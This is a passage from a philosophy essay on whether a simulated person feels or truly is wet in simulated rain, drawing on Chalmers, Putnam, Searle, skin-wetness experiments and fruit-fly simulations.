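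One commenter replied that dfranke was looking at a mostly symmetrical situation from one side. A simulated black hole doesn't swallow the computer, but turning the computer upside down during a game of SimCity, in which the player runs a simulated town, doesn't make the townspeople fall into the sky either. Gravity in each universe, ours and the simulated one, acts only within that universe.

The same is true of rain. The downpour in Mara's street can't wet the rack, and a burst pipe above the rack can't wet Mara, although it might end her world by damaging the computer. Measuring the humidity of the machine room is therefore a poor way to find out about the weather in her street, and vice versa.

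In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) goes further, observing that the relationships within a simulation would stay the same if the computer ran it slowly or intermittently, or stored its numbers as Roman numerals. An operator could stop the program, translate it for a completely different machine and restart it, and only people outside would notice. A simulated person could therefore live in a computer in some dark corner that gave "no external hint" of their joys and pains.

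The commenter was right to qualify "symmetrical" with "mostly." An engineer can end Mara's world by cutting the power, but Mara can't do anything like that to ours. Everything that happens to her is also an event in the host machine, while nothing in the machine room consists of events in her street. The insulation between the two worlds also depends partly on design. Another commenter joked that someone should bring SimCity to a phone with a motion sensor, and a programmer could easily make the townspeople slide when that phone is tilted.

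A further comment questioned whether SimCity contains gravity at all, since its people may stay on the ground more as an astronaut in magnetic boots stays on the hull of a spacecraft. This doubt is reasonable for a crude game but weaker for a simulation that calculates the forces between masses. Even if simulated and real gravity were perfectly symmetrical, that would not settle whether anyone in the simulated town feels heavy, and the people in SimCity presumably feel nothing whichever way up the computer is.

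### Where the feeling happens

The SimCity comment answered a harder question. Someone had told dfranke that the gravity and the qualia both occurred "inside the simulation". Dfranke asked where that was, physically, and saw only two reasonable answers, at the simulator or nowhere. If the qualia are at the simulator, the gravity should be there too, and it isn't. If they are nowhere, neither the qualia nor the gravity is real.

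The objection is serious because "inside the simulation" sounds like the name of a place, but running the program creates no new region of space. Anyone who says that the rain is wet for Mara should be able to say what in our world makes this true.

The SimCity commenter replied that the force holding Sim number 13335 to the ground is on Oak Street, between the park and the corporate tower. According to the commenter, anyone who insists on a location in our universe is as parochial as a Sim who searches the whole city and then denies that dfranke exists. This will satisfy people who already think that simulated events are real. It shouldn't persuade anyone else, because a character in a novel can also have an address, as Sherlock Holmes does at 221B Baker Street, without anyone there feeling the London fog.

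Another commenter denied that real things need a location, arguing that the electromagnetic field is real although it makes no sense to ask where it is. Others disagreed, and "everywhere" seems a fair answer. Even if the field as a whole has no location, it has a strength at every point in our world, and a compass or an aerial responds to it there. A feeling of cold with no connection to any place or physical thing would be far more mysterious.

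The best answer is that Mara's feeling, if she has one, happens in the host machine. The feeling need not be where the cold seems to be. When rain lands on your neck, the cold seems to be on your neck, though the feeling depends on activity in your brain. In the same way, Mara could feel cold on her neck in a simulated street while the process her feeling depended on happened in a rack. Place gives the example of lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. We can't see the charges however closely we look at the flash, and we need different methods to detect them, but the flash and the moving charges are the same event in the same place. An engineer measuring activity in the machine might likewise be measuring Mara's feeling without recognising it.

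Dfranke can still ask why the feeling should be in the machine when the gravity isn't. Gravity depends on mass, and running the program adds no mass to the computer, but it does give the computer a new causal organisation. If feelings depend on that organisation, as functionalists believe, they could be in the machine. If they depend on something more like mass, they couldn't be. So we can't settle where the feeling is without answering the older question of what feelings depend on.

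Dfranke instead located the feelings in hardware outside the computer. Suppose a computer calculates when each synapse in a brain would fire, and a cable connects it to millions of tiny spark plugs arranged in the shape of that brain. Dfranke wrote that the array would have human-like experiences if the plugs fired on schedule, but that the computer without the plugs would not, though dfranke thought the design was probably too crude to work in practice. Commenters noticed that the plugs send nothing back to the computer. If someone pulled out the cable, the simulated person would keep describing her feelings in the same words, so feelings located in the plugs would not affect what she said about them.

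This fits badly with another part of the post, which insists that feelings affect behaviour, as when feeling hot sends dfranke back indoors on a summer day. Dfranke answered that the computer can predict the effects of a spark without producing one, just as we can predict that a ball will fall without letting go of it. That would explain why the simulated person says the right things, but it also means that the sparks play no part in her saying them. Everything that leads her to speak of her feelings is then in the computer, so it is hard to see why the feelings should be in the plugs.

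Locating the feeling in the host also has an awkward consequence, because the host doesn't have to be a computer. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads a reductio*, another LessWrong discussion, considers a person who simulates a brain with pencil and paper. The feeling of a single raindrop would then be spread over a desk, a huge number of sheets of paper and an enormous length of time. One commenter there says the case is puzzling because we picture a clerk with a few scraps of paper. If the process were fast enough for us to talk with the simulated person, the scene would look entirely different, and the clerk would be moving too fast to see. As with Searle's water pipes, this is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the idea is absurd, but it isn't a reason to think that anything on the desk feels cold.

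### The assumption that someone is there

The first premise of the inside-view argument concerns what an experience is like for a subject, so it applies to Mara only if she is one. People who make the argument often assume this without noticing. In the debate about gravity, one commenter proposed adding a moon to dfranke's two spheres. The commenter argued that the spheres exert no real gravity on us, because we aren't in the simulation, but that the moon would experience a real pull. From the moon's point of view, its path would be unalterable, and the commenter wrote that this is what being real feels like. Someone replied that whether the moon has a point of view was the question under discussion, "so we can't prove it by just assuming it". They added that the system is simple enough for a person to write its numbers and equations on a sheet of paper, and asked whether doing so would create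 a universe with its own point of view. The first commenter explained that "point of view" was only a figure of speech, but then had trouble saying, without using it, what made the simulated motion real.

Even a real moon has no point of view. To say that the pull is real for the moon can only mean that the moon moves as the pull requires. "The rain is wet for Mara" can have an equally thin meaning, that the number for water on her coat goes up, her simulated nerves fire and she raises her collar. In that sense it is true by construction. The sentence can also mean that the rain feels wet to her, which doesn't follow. Sandy goes straight from one to the other by saying that simulated people would experience the storm as we do. Moravec writes that conscious inhabitants of a simulation experience their lives whether or not outsiders can see them. That is surely true of any conscious inhabitants,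 but it doesn't tell us whether a simulation has any. (He is generous on this point, since he thinks that even a rock contains a mind under some interpretation.)

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) denies that there could be such inhabitants. It argues that a perfect model of a brain would leave out the feeling of pain, just as a perfect simulation of a rainstorm captures the structure of wetness but lacks its quality. This comparison depends on an ambiguity, because the "quality" of wetness can mean either being wet or feeling wetness. Real rain over an empty ocean is wet, but nobody is there to feel it. To find out whether simulation removes the feeling, we would have to start with a storm that had somebody in it, which returns us to the question about Mara.

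The paper makes a stronger case with its theory of subjects, in which a subject must be a living system that produces and maintains itself. A perfect physical replica of a brain would qualify, but "a simulated subject is not a subject", any more than a simulated whirlpool is a whirlpool. Someone who accepts this theory can agree with every step of the inside-view argument. The machine's dryness would still be irrelevant to how Mara feels, since the simulation would contain no subject to feel anything.

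To get from the inside-view argument to the claim that Mara does feel the rain, one has to add a premise about what experience depends on. Kanai and Ma state one openly. Let *B* be a conscious person, *M* a machine and *Q* some feature of experience, such as feeling wet. If *Q* depends only on a system's causal organisation, and *M* has the same organisation as *B* in the relevant respects, then

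*Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*)

They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that the substantive questions are whether the assumption about *Q* is true and what counts as the same organisation. The proof does show that "it's only a simulation" doesn't by itself rule out experience. They add that anyone who denies that such a machine is conscious must either reject the assumption or say which part of the organisation is missing. Searle would reject the assumption, and the proof gives him no reason not to. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly concludes that Searle's own comparison proves nothing either way, because it presupposes an answer about the level at which consciousness arises.

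A commenter on *We are not living in a simulation* tries to do without any such premise by substituting "brain" for "computer" in dfranke's claims. On this version, a brain is only a physical system of chemicals and electrical impulses that calculates what it ought to feel, so it would be foolish to think that it experiences anything. Since we reject this argument about brains, we shouldn't accept it about computers. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to the host machine only because it is a mechanism. But we believe that brains can carry experience because each of us has a brain and finds that there are experiences, not because we refuted an argument against it. Only Mara could have evidence of that kind about the host machine.

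## Being wet and feeling wet, flying and seeing flight

The inside-view argument treats feeling wet as a state of Mara's and being wet as a condition of her skin or coat. In people, either can occur without the other. Someone washing dishes in rubber gloves can feel cold water around their fingers while their fingers stay dry, and someone taking clothes off the line on a winter evening often can't tell whether the clothes are damp or only cold. People can also fly without seeing flight, as a passenger asleep in an airliner does, or see flight without flying, as when they watch a gull from a bench.

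### How people feel wetness

Insects have humidity receptors, but nobody has found any in human skin, according to the review *Human skin wetness perception* (Filingeri and Havenith, 2015). People seem to learn to recognise wetness from cold and touch together, because water on the skin usually cools it and presses on it lightly. The oldest evidence in the review is from 1900, when Bentley put a sheath over blindfolded people's fingers and dipped the fingers in warm, lukewarm and cold water. They clearly felt wetness, more in cold water than in warm, and at first refused to believe their fingers had stayed dry.

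Filingeri, Redortier and colleagues (2013), in *The role of decreasing contact temperatures in the perception of wetness*, made some people feel wetness without using water. They applied a dry probe to the forearms of nine women for 30 seconds at a time. The probe was 2, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 °C colder than the woman's skin, and she knew only which part of her body it would touch. Of the 54 contacts, 19 felt wet. All 19 came from five of the women, who felt wetness when their skin cooled by 0.14 to 0.41 °C per second. Filingeri and Havenith cite measurements in which small drops of water cooled the skin by 0.05 to 0.2 °C per second, which overlaps that range.

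In *Thermal and tactile interactions in the perception of local skin wetness* (2013), Filingeri, Redortier and colleagues applied cold, dry contact to eight women's backs at two pressures. Colder contact felt wet more often, but pressing harder weakened the illusion, even though the skin cooled about as much. One explanation in the review is that people haven't learned to expect firm pressure from sweat or from putting a hand in water.

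*Why wet feels wet?* (Filingeri, Fournet and colleagues, 2014) used real water. Thirteen blindfolded men touched cotton that always held the same amount of water but was at 25, 30 or 35 °C. It felt wettest when it was coldest, and temperature made more difference when the skin stayed still against it. Moving against the cotton made it feel wetter at every temperature. When the researchers reduced activity in the nerve fibres that carry cold and light touch, the men felt less wetness. The paper models this as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the brain combines incoming signals with what it has learned about how wet things usually feel.

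People can also touch a wet surface without noticing that it is wet. In *Warm temperature stimulus suppresses the perception of skin wetness*, Filingeri, Redortier and colleagues (2014) applied wet and dry surfaces to the backs of seven people. Each surface was 4 or 8 °C warmer than the skin, and the participants did not notice that some of the surfaces were wet.

These experiments were small and came from one research group. The 2013 forearm result also shows that cold alone doesn't make everyone feel wet. More recently, *Skin wetness perception across body sites in children and adolescents* tested 74 people, from schoolchildren to older adults, and found the same effect of cold with real water. With 0.8 millilitres of water each time, participants rated very cold contact on the forearm about 35 points wetter on a 100-point scale than contact at a neutral temperature. They rated very hot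 contact in between, which suggests that cold isn't the only cue. Sweat is further evidence of this, since people feel it even as their skin warms up. Filingeri and Havenith suspect that people notice their clothes sticking to them.

Illusory wetness can affect what people do. *Cold and heavy* describes an experiment in which eight volunteers lifted a 400-gram object by dry brass surfaces that were either at room temperature or cooled to 16 °C. They rated the cold brass as wetter and gripped it about 25% harder.

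So even in real rain, no nerve carries a signal specific to water. A simulation of Mara would have to reproduce the signals about cold, pressure and friction, and her brain's response to them.

### How people see flight

To see movement, a visual system has to compare what it receives now with what it received a moment ago. For example, two light-sensitive cells, A and B, might sit side by side and send signals to a third cell. The third cell receives B's signal at once and A's after a delay of 20 milliseconds, and it fires only when the two arrive together. If the dark image of a gull crosses A and reaches B 20 milliseconds later, the signals arrive together and the third cell fires. If the gull flies the other way at the same speed, A's signal arrives 40 milliseconds after B's and the third cell does not fire. The third cell therefore detects movement in one direction, although none of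 the cells moves.

Real visual systems are more complicated than this. When Mara's eyes follow the gull, for instance, its image hardly moves across her retinas, so her brain must also account for her eye movements. People can also see movement when the thing they are watching is still, as when a cinema audience sees a gull cross the sky while the projector shows a series of still pictures.

### One second on Mara's forearm

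Suppose the rain has left a film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick on Mara's forearm, and the film has warmed to 32 °C, the same temperature as her skin. For one square centimetre and a time step of one second, the program might do the following:

1. **Water.** The rule for evaporation moves 0.025 milligrams from the film, which holds 10 milligrams, into the simulated air.
2. **Heat.** Evaporating a gram of water takes about 2.4 kilojoules, known as its latent heat, so the program subtracts 0.000025 × 2,400 = 0.06 joules from the skin and the film.
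3. **Temperature.** The top millimetre of skin and the film together lose about 0.4 joules for each degree they cool. The temperature therefore falls by 0.06 ÷ 0.4 = 0.15 °C, and the stored number changes from 32.00 to 31.85.
4. **Nerves.** Suppose that a simulated cold receptor fires 8 times a second when the temperature is steady, plus 40 times for each degree per second of cooling. (These two figures are invented.) It now fires 8 + 40 × 0.15 = 14 times a second.

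A fuller model would also include the warmth of Mara's blood and the wind carrying heat away from her arm. Even so, a fall of 0.15 °C in a second is within the range that Filingeri and Havenith give for wetted skin. It also just reaches the slowest rate of cooling at which the dry probe felt wet to some of the women.

Meanwhile, the host machine gets warmer. If it draws 300 watts and takes two seconds to calculate this step for all of Mara, it turns 600 joules of electricity into heat. That is ten thousand times the 0.06 joules that the program subtracted from this patch of her skin. Her simulated skin can cool while the chips warm, because storing a lower temperature doesn't make a chip colder.

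For the signals behind a feeling of wetness to reach Mara's brain, the simulation would need at least:

- something that cools her skin at about the right speed, such as evaporating water or cold rain
- skin whose temperature can fall, with blood that warms it again
- cold receptors that respond to the speed of cooling as well as to the temperature
- touch receptors that respond to light pressure and to wet cloth sticking or slipping
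- nerves that carry both kinds of signal to the brain with roughly the right timing
- a brain that has learned to associate this combination with water.

If Mara's brain is a close copy of an adult's, it already contains what that adult learned from years of baths and rain. A simulated brain with normal wiring but no such history might receive the same signals and register only cold and a light touch.

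A programmer could delete the rain, lower Mara's skin temperature directly and add a light touch. Her brain would then receive the signals of wetness while her skin was dry, much as the brains of Bentley's volunteers did. The programmer could also make the rain as warm as her skin and let it soak in gently. Her sleeve would then be wet in the simulated world, but her brain would receive little sign of it. Being wet and receiving the signals of wetness can therefore occur separately inside the simulation too, whether or not Mara has any experiences.

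### A hot shower

A human visitor with a headset has a problem that Mara doesn't, because it may be hard to feed the visitor a convincing world. In a footnote to *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, a talk on Chalmers's book, Godfrey-Smith (2023) wonders whether Chalmers underestimates this difficulty, and lists a hot shower and a skateboard crash as "VR-resistant or simulation-resistant" experiences.

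A headset can't make the visitor feel a shower, because it supplies neither heat nor the pressure of moving water all over her body. Rain might be easier. *Thermal illusions for thermal displays* reviews how cold and touch can combine to make people feel water that isn't there, so a sleeve with cooling pads might make drizzle feel passably real. The sleeve couldn't do this for a hot shower, which lacks the cooling that usually suggests water.

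But these are difficulties in getting signals into a body outside the simulation. Mara's skin is simulated along with the water, so the program can warm it by changing a number, without any equipment touching her. She can also be hurt in a skateboard crash, at least in the sense that her simulated bones can break and her simulated nerves respond.

Godfrey-Smith wrote "simulation-resistant" as well as "VR-resistant", so some of the difficulty might remain for her. Simulating splashing water takes a lot of computing, though a coarse model would probably do if it gave her skin the right temperatures and pressures. He also doubts that a computer could have experiences like ours, because he thinks they depend on physical details of brain activity. That doubt is much more serious, but it applies as much to seeing a gull as to taking a hot shower.

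### Simulated flies

Nobody can simulate these steps for a person, but researchers have simulated some of them for fruit flies. So far, they have mostly modeled flight and motion detection in separate projects.

The most detailed simulated flying body is the fruit fly in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). It has 67 parts, which can move relative to one another in 102 ways. A physics program calculates gravity, contact with the ground and the grip of the feet. It uses a formula to calculate the force on each wing from the wing's size, shape and motion and the air's density and viscosity, rather than simulating a volume of moving air. The formula covers turbulence only through its average effect. On one processor core, 10 milliseconds of flight took 421.5 milliseconds to compute, so the simulation was about 42 times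 slower than real time.

An artificial neural network, rather than a model of a fly's brain, moves the wings. The network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which the researchers trained by rewarding it for following the recorded paths of real flies. On 56 new flight paths, its median distance from the target was 0.25 millimetres. This flight controller received signals about balance and body position but no images. For two further tasks, the researchers gave the fly eyes of 32 by 32 pixels and trained a second network to steer. The fly then learned to keep a steady height over bumps and to follow a winding trench. The model has idealised motors at its joints instead of muscles.

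An earlier model detects motion but has no body. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a simulated network from the connectome, or wiring map, of the part of the fly's brain that processes visual motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They adjusted 734 numbers that the map didn't supply, such as the strength of a single synapse, until the network could estimate motion in film clips. A separate program read the estimate from the simulated neurons. It received their activity at only one instant at a time and couldn't detect motion by itself, so the comparison between past and present had to take place in the simulated fly circuit.

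Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the model with 26 earlier studies of real flies. It correctly picked out the T4 and T5 cells, which respond to edges moving in particular directions, although its training used no recordings of neurons. This is much better evidence that a model works like a fly than lifelike movement would be. But the model leaves out most of the brain, electrical synapses, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and supporting cells called glia.

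Several groups tried to connect a brain model to a body in 2026. Eon Systems' virtual fly includes the motion-vision model, and in the brain model, neurons that respond to approaching objects can activate neurons involved in escape. The fly did not flee because the company had not yet given the body an escape response.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, got further with movement by using more training. They kept the fly's wiring fixed but trained the properties of individual neurons and the links that carry signals in from the senses and out to the body. The network learned to walk, turn and fly, first by imitating existing controllers for the body built by Vaxenburg and colleagues and then through rewards. In the fastest walking turns, its average heading error was 8.3°, compared with 13.6° for a network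 with shuffled connections, so the real wiring seems to have helped.

That doesn't mean the simulated neurons were doing what they do in a fly. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a fly's body walk with a worm's nervous system, feeding the fly's sensory signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system, because all the learning happened in the link to the legs. The two results are compatible, since the right wiring could make a task easier to learn without being necessary for it.

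*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) avoided this problem by using fixed rules to connect motor neurons to the body. It simulated two complete nervous systems, one from a female fly and one from a male, with about 160,000 neurons each. Both simulated flies extended their mouthparts when they tasted sugar and resisted when a leg was pushed. Neither produced coordinated walking or stable flight. Without an added controller, the free-flying model tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and flying, which the simulated neurons could steer.

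The closest thing in the study to Mara watching the gull was a dark disc that grew on one side of the fly, as an approaching object would. In the male network, a large neuron called the giant fibre, which triggers escape, fired 114 to 123 times a second on that side. A detector that Muñoz Arias added to read this neuron signalled take-off in all 16 runs under each of 12 conditions, but never for a shrinking disc. The female network never produced a take-off signal. The program had rendered the images earlier for a motionless fly and then replayed them. The fly couldn't have taken off, because the study used one body for walking and another for flying.

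None of this shows that a simulated fly has visual experiences. The researchers measured firing rates, joint angles and distances from a target. Responding to approaching objects doesn't establish experience, since a car that brakes for pedestrians does that too. There is even less reason to think the flies feel rain. Real insects, unlike people, can sense humidity directly, but Vaxenburg and colleagues and Muñoz Arias describe no sense of humidity or temperature in their models. So water evaporating from a simulated leg could not affect the simulated brain.

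## Whether a simulated observer is right to say that she is wet

Suppose that Mara does have experiences, and that cold rain feels to her much as it feels to us. Godfrey-Smith gives only a 10% probability to the view that a computer could produce roughly humanlike experience in a simulated being at all, but supposing it lets us ask a question that the physiology of wetness can't answer. If Mara says "I am wet" and "That gull is flying", is she right? An engineer who thinks she is wrong, because the rack contains neither rain nor birds, is assuming that Mara's words mean the same as the engineer's.

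### Twin Earth and the brain in a vat

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is like ours except for the liquid in its lakes and clouds. The liquid looks, tastes and behaves like water, and the inhabitants call it "water", but it is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. The New Statesman (2025) tells the story with a woman called Sarah and her double, Twin Sarah, who have the same psychological states. Putnam held that they still mean different things by "water", because Sarah is talking about H2O and Twin Sarah about XYZ. He set the story centuries ago, before anyone could have told the liquids apart, so the difference in meaning must come from the liquid each of them has been drinking and washing in, not from what they know.

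Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, adds a traveller carried by magic from Earth to Twin Earth. If the traveller pointed at a puddle and thought "That's water", the thought would be false, but a local who had the same thought about the same puddle would be right.

Searle questioned this view, suggesting that once we learn the chemistry we could just as well go on using "water" for anything with water's basic properties, XYZ included. Putnam's view has still been very influential. In 1981 he applied it to a brain that has always been in a vat. The brain has never dealt with brains or vats, only with signals from a computer, so its word "brain" doesn't refer to brains. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it therefore isn't thinking the truth that we would express in those words. Putnam suggested that its words might refer to processes inside the computer.

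If so, Mara's "rain" could refer to something in the host machine. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks Putnam's argument for it is too quick, because contact with something doesn't guarantee that a word refers to it. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. They had contact with real fires, but there was no phlogiston for the word to refer to. Someone still has to show that Mara's "rain", unlike "phlogiston", refers to something.

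### Water made of bits

Chalmers asks us to suppose that physicists discovered a level beneath electrons, where some rule keeps updating a vast number of bits. They would still say that electrons and tables exist, but would add that tables are ultimately made of bits. According to Chalmers, someone who has always lived in a detailed simulation is in much the same position. If she found out, she should still believe that it has rained, and conclude that rain is made of bits.

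Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, gives a compact version of the argument about photons. It can be adapted to water:

1. Water is whatever plays the role of water, which includes falling from clouds, soaking cloth and cooling skin.
2. In Mara's surroundings, digital states play that role.
3. So in Mara's surroundings, water is digital.

Mara can conclude that she is wet, but only in her own language. Chalmers says that if we don't live in a simulation, virtual hands are not hands, because our word "hand" refers to the things we grew up with. Virtual water isn't water for the same reason. The engineer's "There is no water in the rack" and Mara's "I am wet" can both be true, each in the speaker's own language. Hofstadter's Chris, who insists that a simulated storm is never genuinely wet, need not be contradicting the people it drenches.

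In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) uses the term "virtual digitalism" for the general view that virtual objects are real digital objects. Mara's coat, for example, is a real pattern of activity in a computer, and it has effects there.

Chalmers adds the condition that the computation has to be connected to somebody's experience in the right way. Where nobody is connected, he would call it "simply a simulation". The toy storm of 310 numbers has no inhabitants, so this argument does not show that it contains water. Adding Mara would change that, but only if she has experiences. Whether there is wetness in the simulated world therefore depends partly on whether anyone is there to feel it. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, argues that if Chalmers is right about virtual reality, he should say the same about the objects in scientific simulations. Chalmers could agree that a weather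 model contains digital objects, but they still wouldn't be what anyone calls water, since the forecasters' word refers to the stuff outside the window.

The first premise, that playing the role is enough, is the most open to attack. A wet sleeve has water on it, and being on something is a spatial relation, but the numbers for the water and the sleeve could be anywhere in the computer's memory. Terry Horgan, in a commentary on *Reality+*, argues that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties. On his view, a brain in a vat mistakenly attributes those same properties to its surroundings.

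Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that we experience space as a fixed container with Euclidean geometry, and that modern physics suggests no such container exists. Yet the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If ordinary beliefs about size are still true after relativity, they could also be true if distances turn out to be digital.

Christopher Peacocke imagined a flat world of sounds in which a sound affects only others close to it in pitch. Pitch would then act in some ways like a third dimension, but nobody would call it one. Chalmers answers that this depends on what else pitch does. If pitch had always produced our experience of depth, and we found this out, we would say that depth was partly a matter of pitch. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch plays no part in perception.

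Stored distances affect what Mara perceives because they determine which simulated light reaches her eyes. This makes hers the easier kind of case for Chalmers. The comparison with relativity is less convincing, because relativity replaced one account of physical space with a better one. Someone could accept it and still deny that a difference between two stored numbers is a distance in any sense.

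### Libraries, cats and gulls

According to *It's real All the way down*, a review of *Reality+*, Chalmers thinks a virtual library is a real library but a virtual cat is not a real cat, because a cat has to be flesh and bones. He expects the meanings of some of these words to shift as people get used to virtual things. Brey (2014) similarly suggests that a virtual game of chess against an opponent seems to be a real game of chess, and that virtual money may be real money if people can exchange it for dollars, but that a virtual apple is only a picture that responds to a computer's inputs.

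Twin Earth provides a test for sorting such words. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if twin speakers could use it for different things without either deferring to other people's usage. "Water" and "hair" are Twin-Earthable. He thinks that "friend" and "action" are not, and that a person in a simulation can therefore have friends and perform actions in exactly our sense.

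"Gull" works like "cat". An animal on Twin Earth with a different ancestry and chemistry might look just like a gull without being one. So Mara's word "gull" applies to whatever crosses her sky, but our word doesn't.

"Wet" is harder to classify. The word requires a liquid but not a specific one, so a coat soaked in beer or petrol is wet. If Hanley's traveller got caught in a shower of XYZ, "This is water" would be false but "I'm wet" would be true. "Flying" is even less restrictive, since gulls, bats and airliners all fly. If Chalmers is right about "action", a simulated gull might really fly, in our sense of the word, through simulated air, even though it isn't really a gull.

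But beer, petrol and XYZ are all matter. We have never needed the word "wet" to tell matter from data, so the way we use it doesn't settle whether it requires matter. Hanley considers a general version of this point, which he calls global structuralism. A word that seems to stand for a function may also require a certain structure, and nobody notices because everything in the speaker's world has it. In that case, "wet" and "flying" mean something different in Mara's language than in ours.

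Hanley is led to this idea by a puzzle about words that do carry over, because they might apply to the same person twice, with opposite results. For example, a brain in a vat in Tucson, a desert city, might believe that it isn't in a desert city. A similar puzzle arises for Mara if engineers run her program on a machine immersed in liquid coolant while the sun shines in her street. She says "I am dry," and the puzzle is whether she is also wet.

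Chalmers answers this well. If a brain sits alone in a dark room, it doesn't follow that the person is in a dark room, because what counts is the world that the person's senses and movements are connected to. Mara's skin is dry, and no coolant is touching it. The answer works less well for Hanley's own example, because if someone asks where Mara is, "in the street" and "in a data centre" both seem reasonable replies.

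Chalmers also describes virtual things in our own language, calling a virtual rose "virtually red". Declos explains in *Virtual properties* that this means the rose produces reddish experiences under the normal conditions for virtual reality, such as looking through a working headset. A definition of that kind is risky for wetness, since dry things can feel wet and wet things can fail to feel wet. Declos proposes an alternative condition, that the object has a role in its own environment like that of the ordinary property. A simulated sleeve that drips, clings and cools as it dries would then be virtually wet whether or not Mara notices.

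### Rain as make-believe

Virtual fictionalists accept that the computer contains data but deny that the data is the rain. They think the rain is fictional. Declos reports that Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman treat the real things behind a virtual scene as props in a game of make-believe, like a stick that children pretend is a sword.

Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, argues that even a virtual object people can use remains partly fictional, or "half-real", because its designers implement only some features of the original. A virtual calculator can add, but nobody can use it as a paperweight. In one programming tutorial, a virtual laser hits a target or misses it, and there is no light in between. Juul estimates that a weak real laser emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons a second, while a 2018 computer could do perhaps 10¹³ calculations in that time, so it would have had to handle about 3,000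 photons per calculation. Adding detail helps only partly, because the added parts are simplified too.

Mara's rain would have gaps of the kind Juul describes. It might soak cloth but fail to dissolve salt or conduct electricity, if nobody had written rules for those. She would then be wrong to say that rain is made of molecules. But she could still be right that she is wet, because that claim doesn't depend on molecules. Chalmers considers a simulation that leaves out all microscopic detail and concludes that its inhabitants would have false scientific beliefs but true beliefs about tables.

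Make-believe also requires someone to pretend. Juul writes about users who know that a virtual axe is a simplified version of a real one. Mara doesn't treat her rain as a version of anything else, and she isn't pretending to be wet. An engineer who watches her on a monitor and says "She's soaked" may well be pretending, but that doesn't make Mara's own statement make-believe.

### Three people in one shower

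Imagine three people in the same simulated shower. One is Mara as she has been so far, a woman who was born in the simulation. Another is a different Mara, whom engineers copied into it yesterday from a biological woman without telling her. The third is a human visitor with a headset, whose real clothes stay dry. If "wet" requires a material liquid when we say it, and if we take each remark literally, Chalmers's account gives these results:

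| Speaker | "I am wet" | "That gull is flying" | "It rained when I was seven" | "I feel wet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, born there | True | True | True | True |
| Mara, copied yesterday | False | False | True, if she is still the same person | True |
| Visitor with a headset | False | False | True | False |

The Mara who was born in the simulation has known only simulated rain, so her words refer to that rain. She can still be wrong about being wet, for instance if a programmer gives her the signals of wetness while her simulated skin is dry.

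Her childhood memories are true only if the program actually simulated her childhood. Engineers could instead have created her this morning as an adult with invented memories. Chalmers thinks most of such a person's beliefs about her present surroundings would still be true, but many of her beliefs about the past would be false.

In his talk on *Reality+*, Godfrey-Smith set aside the question of how many of our beliefs would be true in a simulation, because he was more concerned with what we could rely on. Chalmers replied that people can suspect they are in a simulation without doubting their memories. Godfrey-Smith agreed that they *can*, but asked what reason they would have to trust memories that, by their own account, are "under the control of hidden agents with unknown motives".

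This seems right about anyone who has begun to suspect, and Chalmers gives no guarantee against it. He says he has argued that such beliefs are true, not that they amount to knowledge. But this doesn't affect whether Mara's sleeve is wet. The engineers don't share her difficulty, because they can look up when they started the program.

For the copied Mara, the nearest case in Chalmers's essay is a man whom someone secretly connected to a simulation yesterday. He believes that he is in a casino in Las Vegas. He is wrong, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where he has spent his life, and in that world he is in a laboratory. His older beliefs, such as that there is water in the oceans, remain true. In the same way, the copied Mara means our kind of rain and our kind of gull, and neither is present. (If "wet" turned out to cover digital liquids as well as petrol and beer, her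 "I am wet" would be true after all. "That gull" would still be a mistake.)

The copied Mara differs from the man in the casino, who still has his own brain. Hers is simulated, and if copying creates a new person, she has never stood in real rain. But her words and memories come from a woman who had, and people can refer to things they never encountered through others who did, as we do when we talk about Napoleon. It is reasonable to think that her word "rain" still means what ours does.

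The two Maras might be alike neuron for neuron as they say "I am wet", with one of them right and the other wrong. Anyone who finds this absurd should probably also reject Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. Chalmers ties the meaning of such words to the world where a person has lived for most of her life, so after enough decades in the simulation, the copied Mara's claim to be wet would presumably become true, though nobody could say exactly when.

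If the visitor's remark "I'm soaked" is about her own body, it is false, as she can confirm by touching her arm. She is more likely to be talking about her avatar, the figure that represents her. Koch gives a good account of such remarks in *Chalmers on virtual reality*. Some people dress up and act out *The Lord of the Rings*, and a bystander shouts that Gandalf has just saved Frodo's life. The bystander means that the actors are doing what counts in the story as saving Frodo. Similarly, the visitor means that the program is in a state that counts in its story as her being soaked, so her remark would be false if her avatar were standing under a roof.

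Koch uses the example against Chalmers. In *Reality+*, Chalmers lists five marks of a real thing: it exists, has effects, doesn't depend on anyone's mind, is roughly as people believe it to be, and is a genuine case of its kind. He thinks a visitor's virtual objects have the first four and that this is enough to call them real. Koch points out that the actors also have all four, but nobody concludes that one of them is Gandalf.

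This is a strong objection, but it applies only to visits. Koch grants, for the sake of argument, that the objects in a lifelong simulation have all five marks. One can therefore be a fictionalist about the visitor's rain and a realist about the rain that falls on the Mara who was born in the simulation, even though the same stored numbers underlie both.

### Whether she sees the gull

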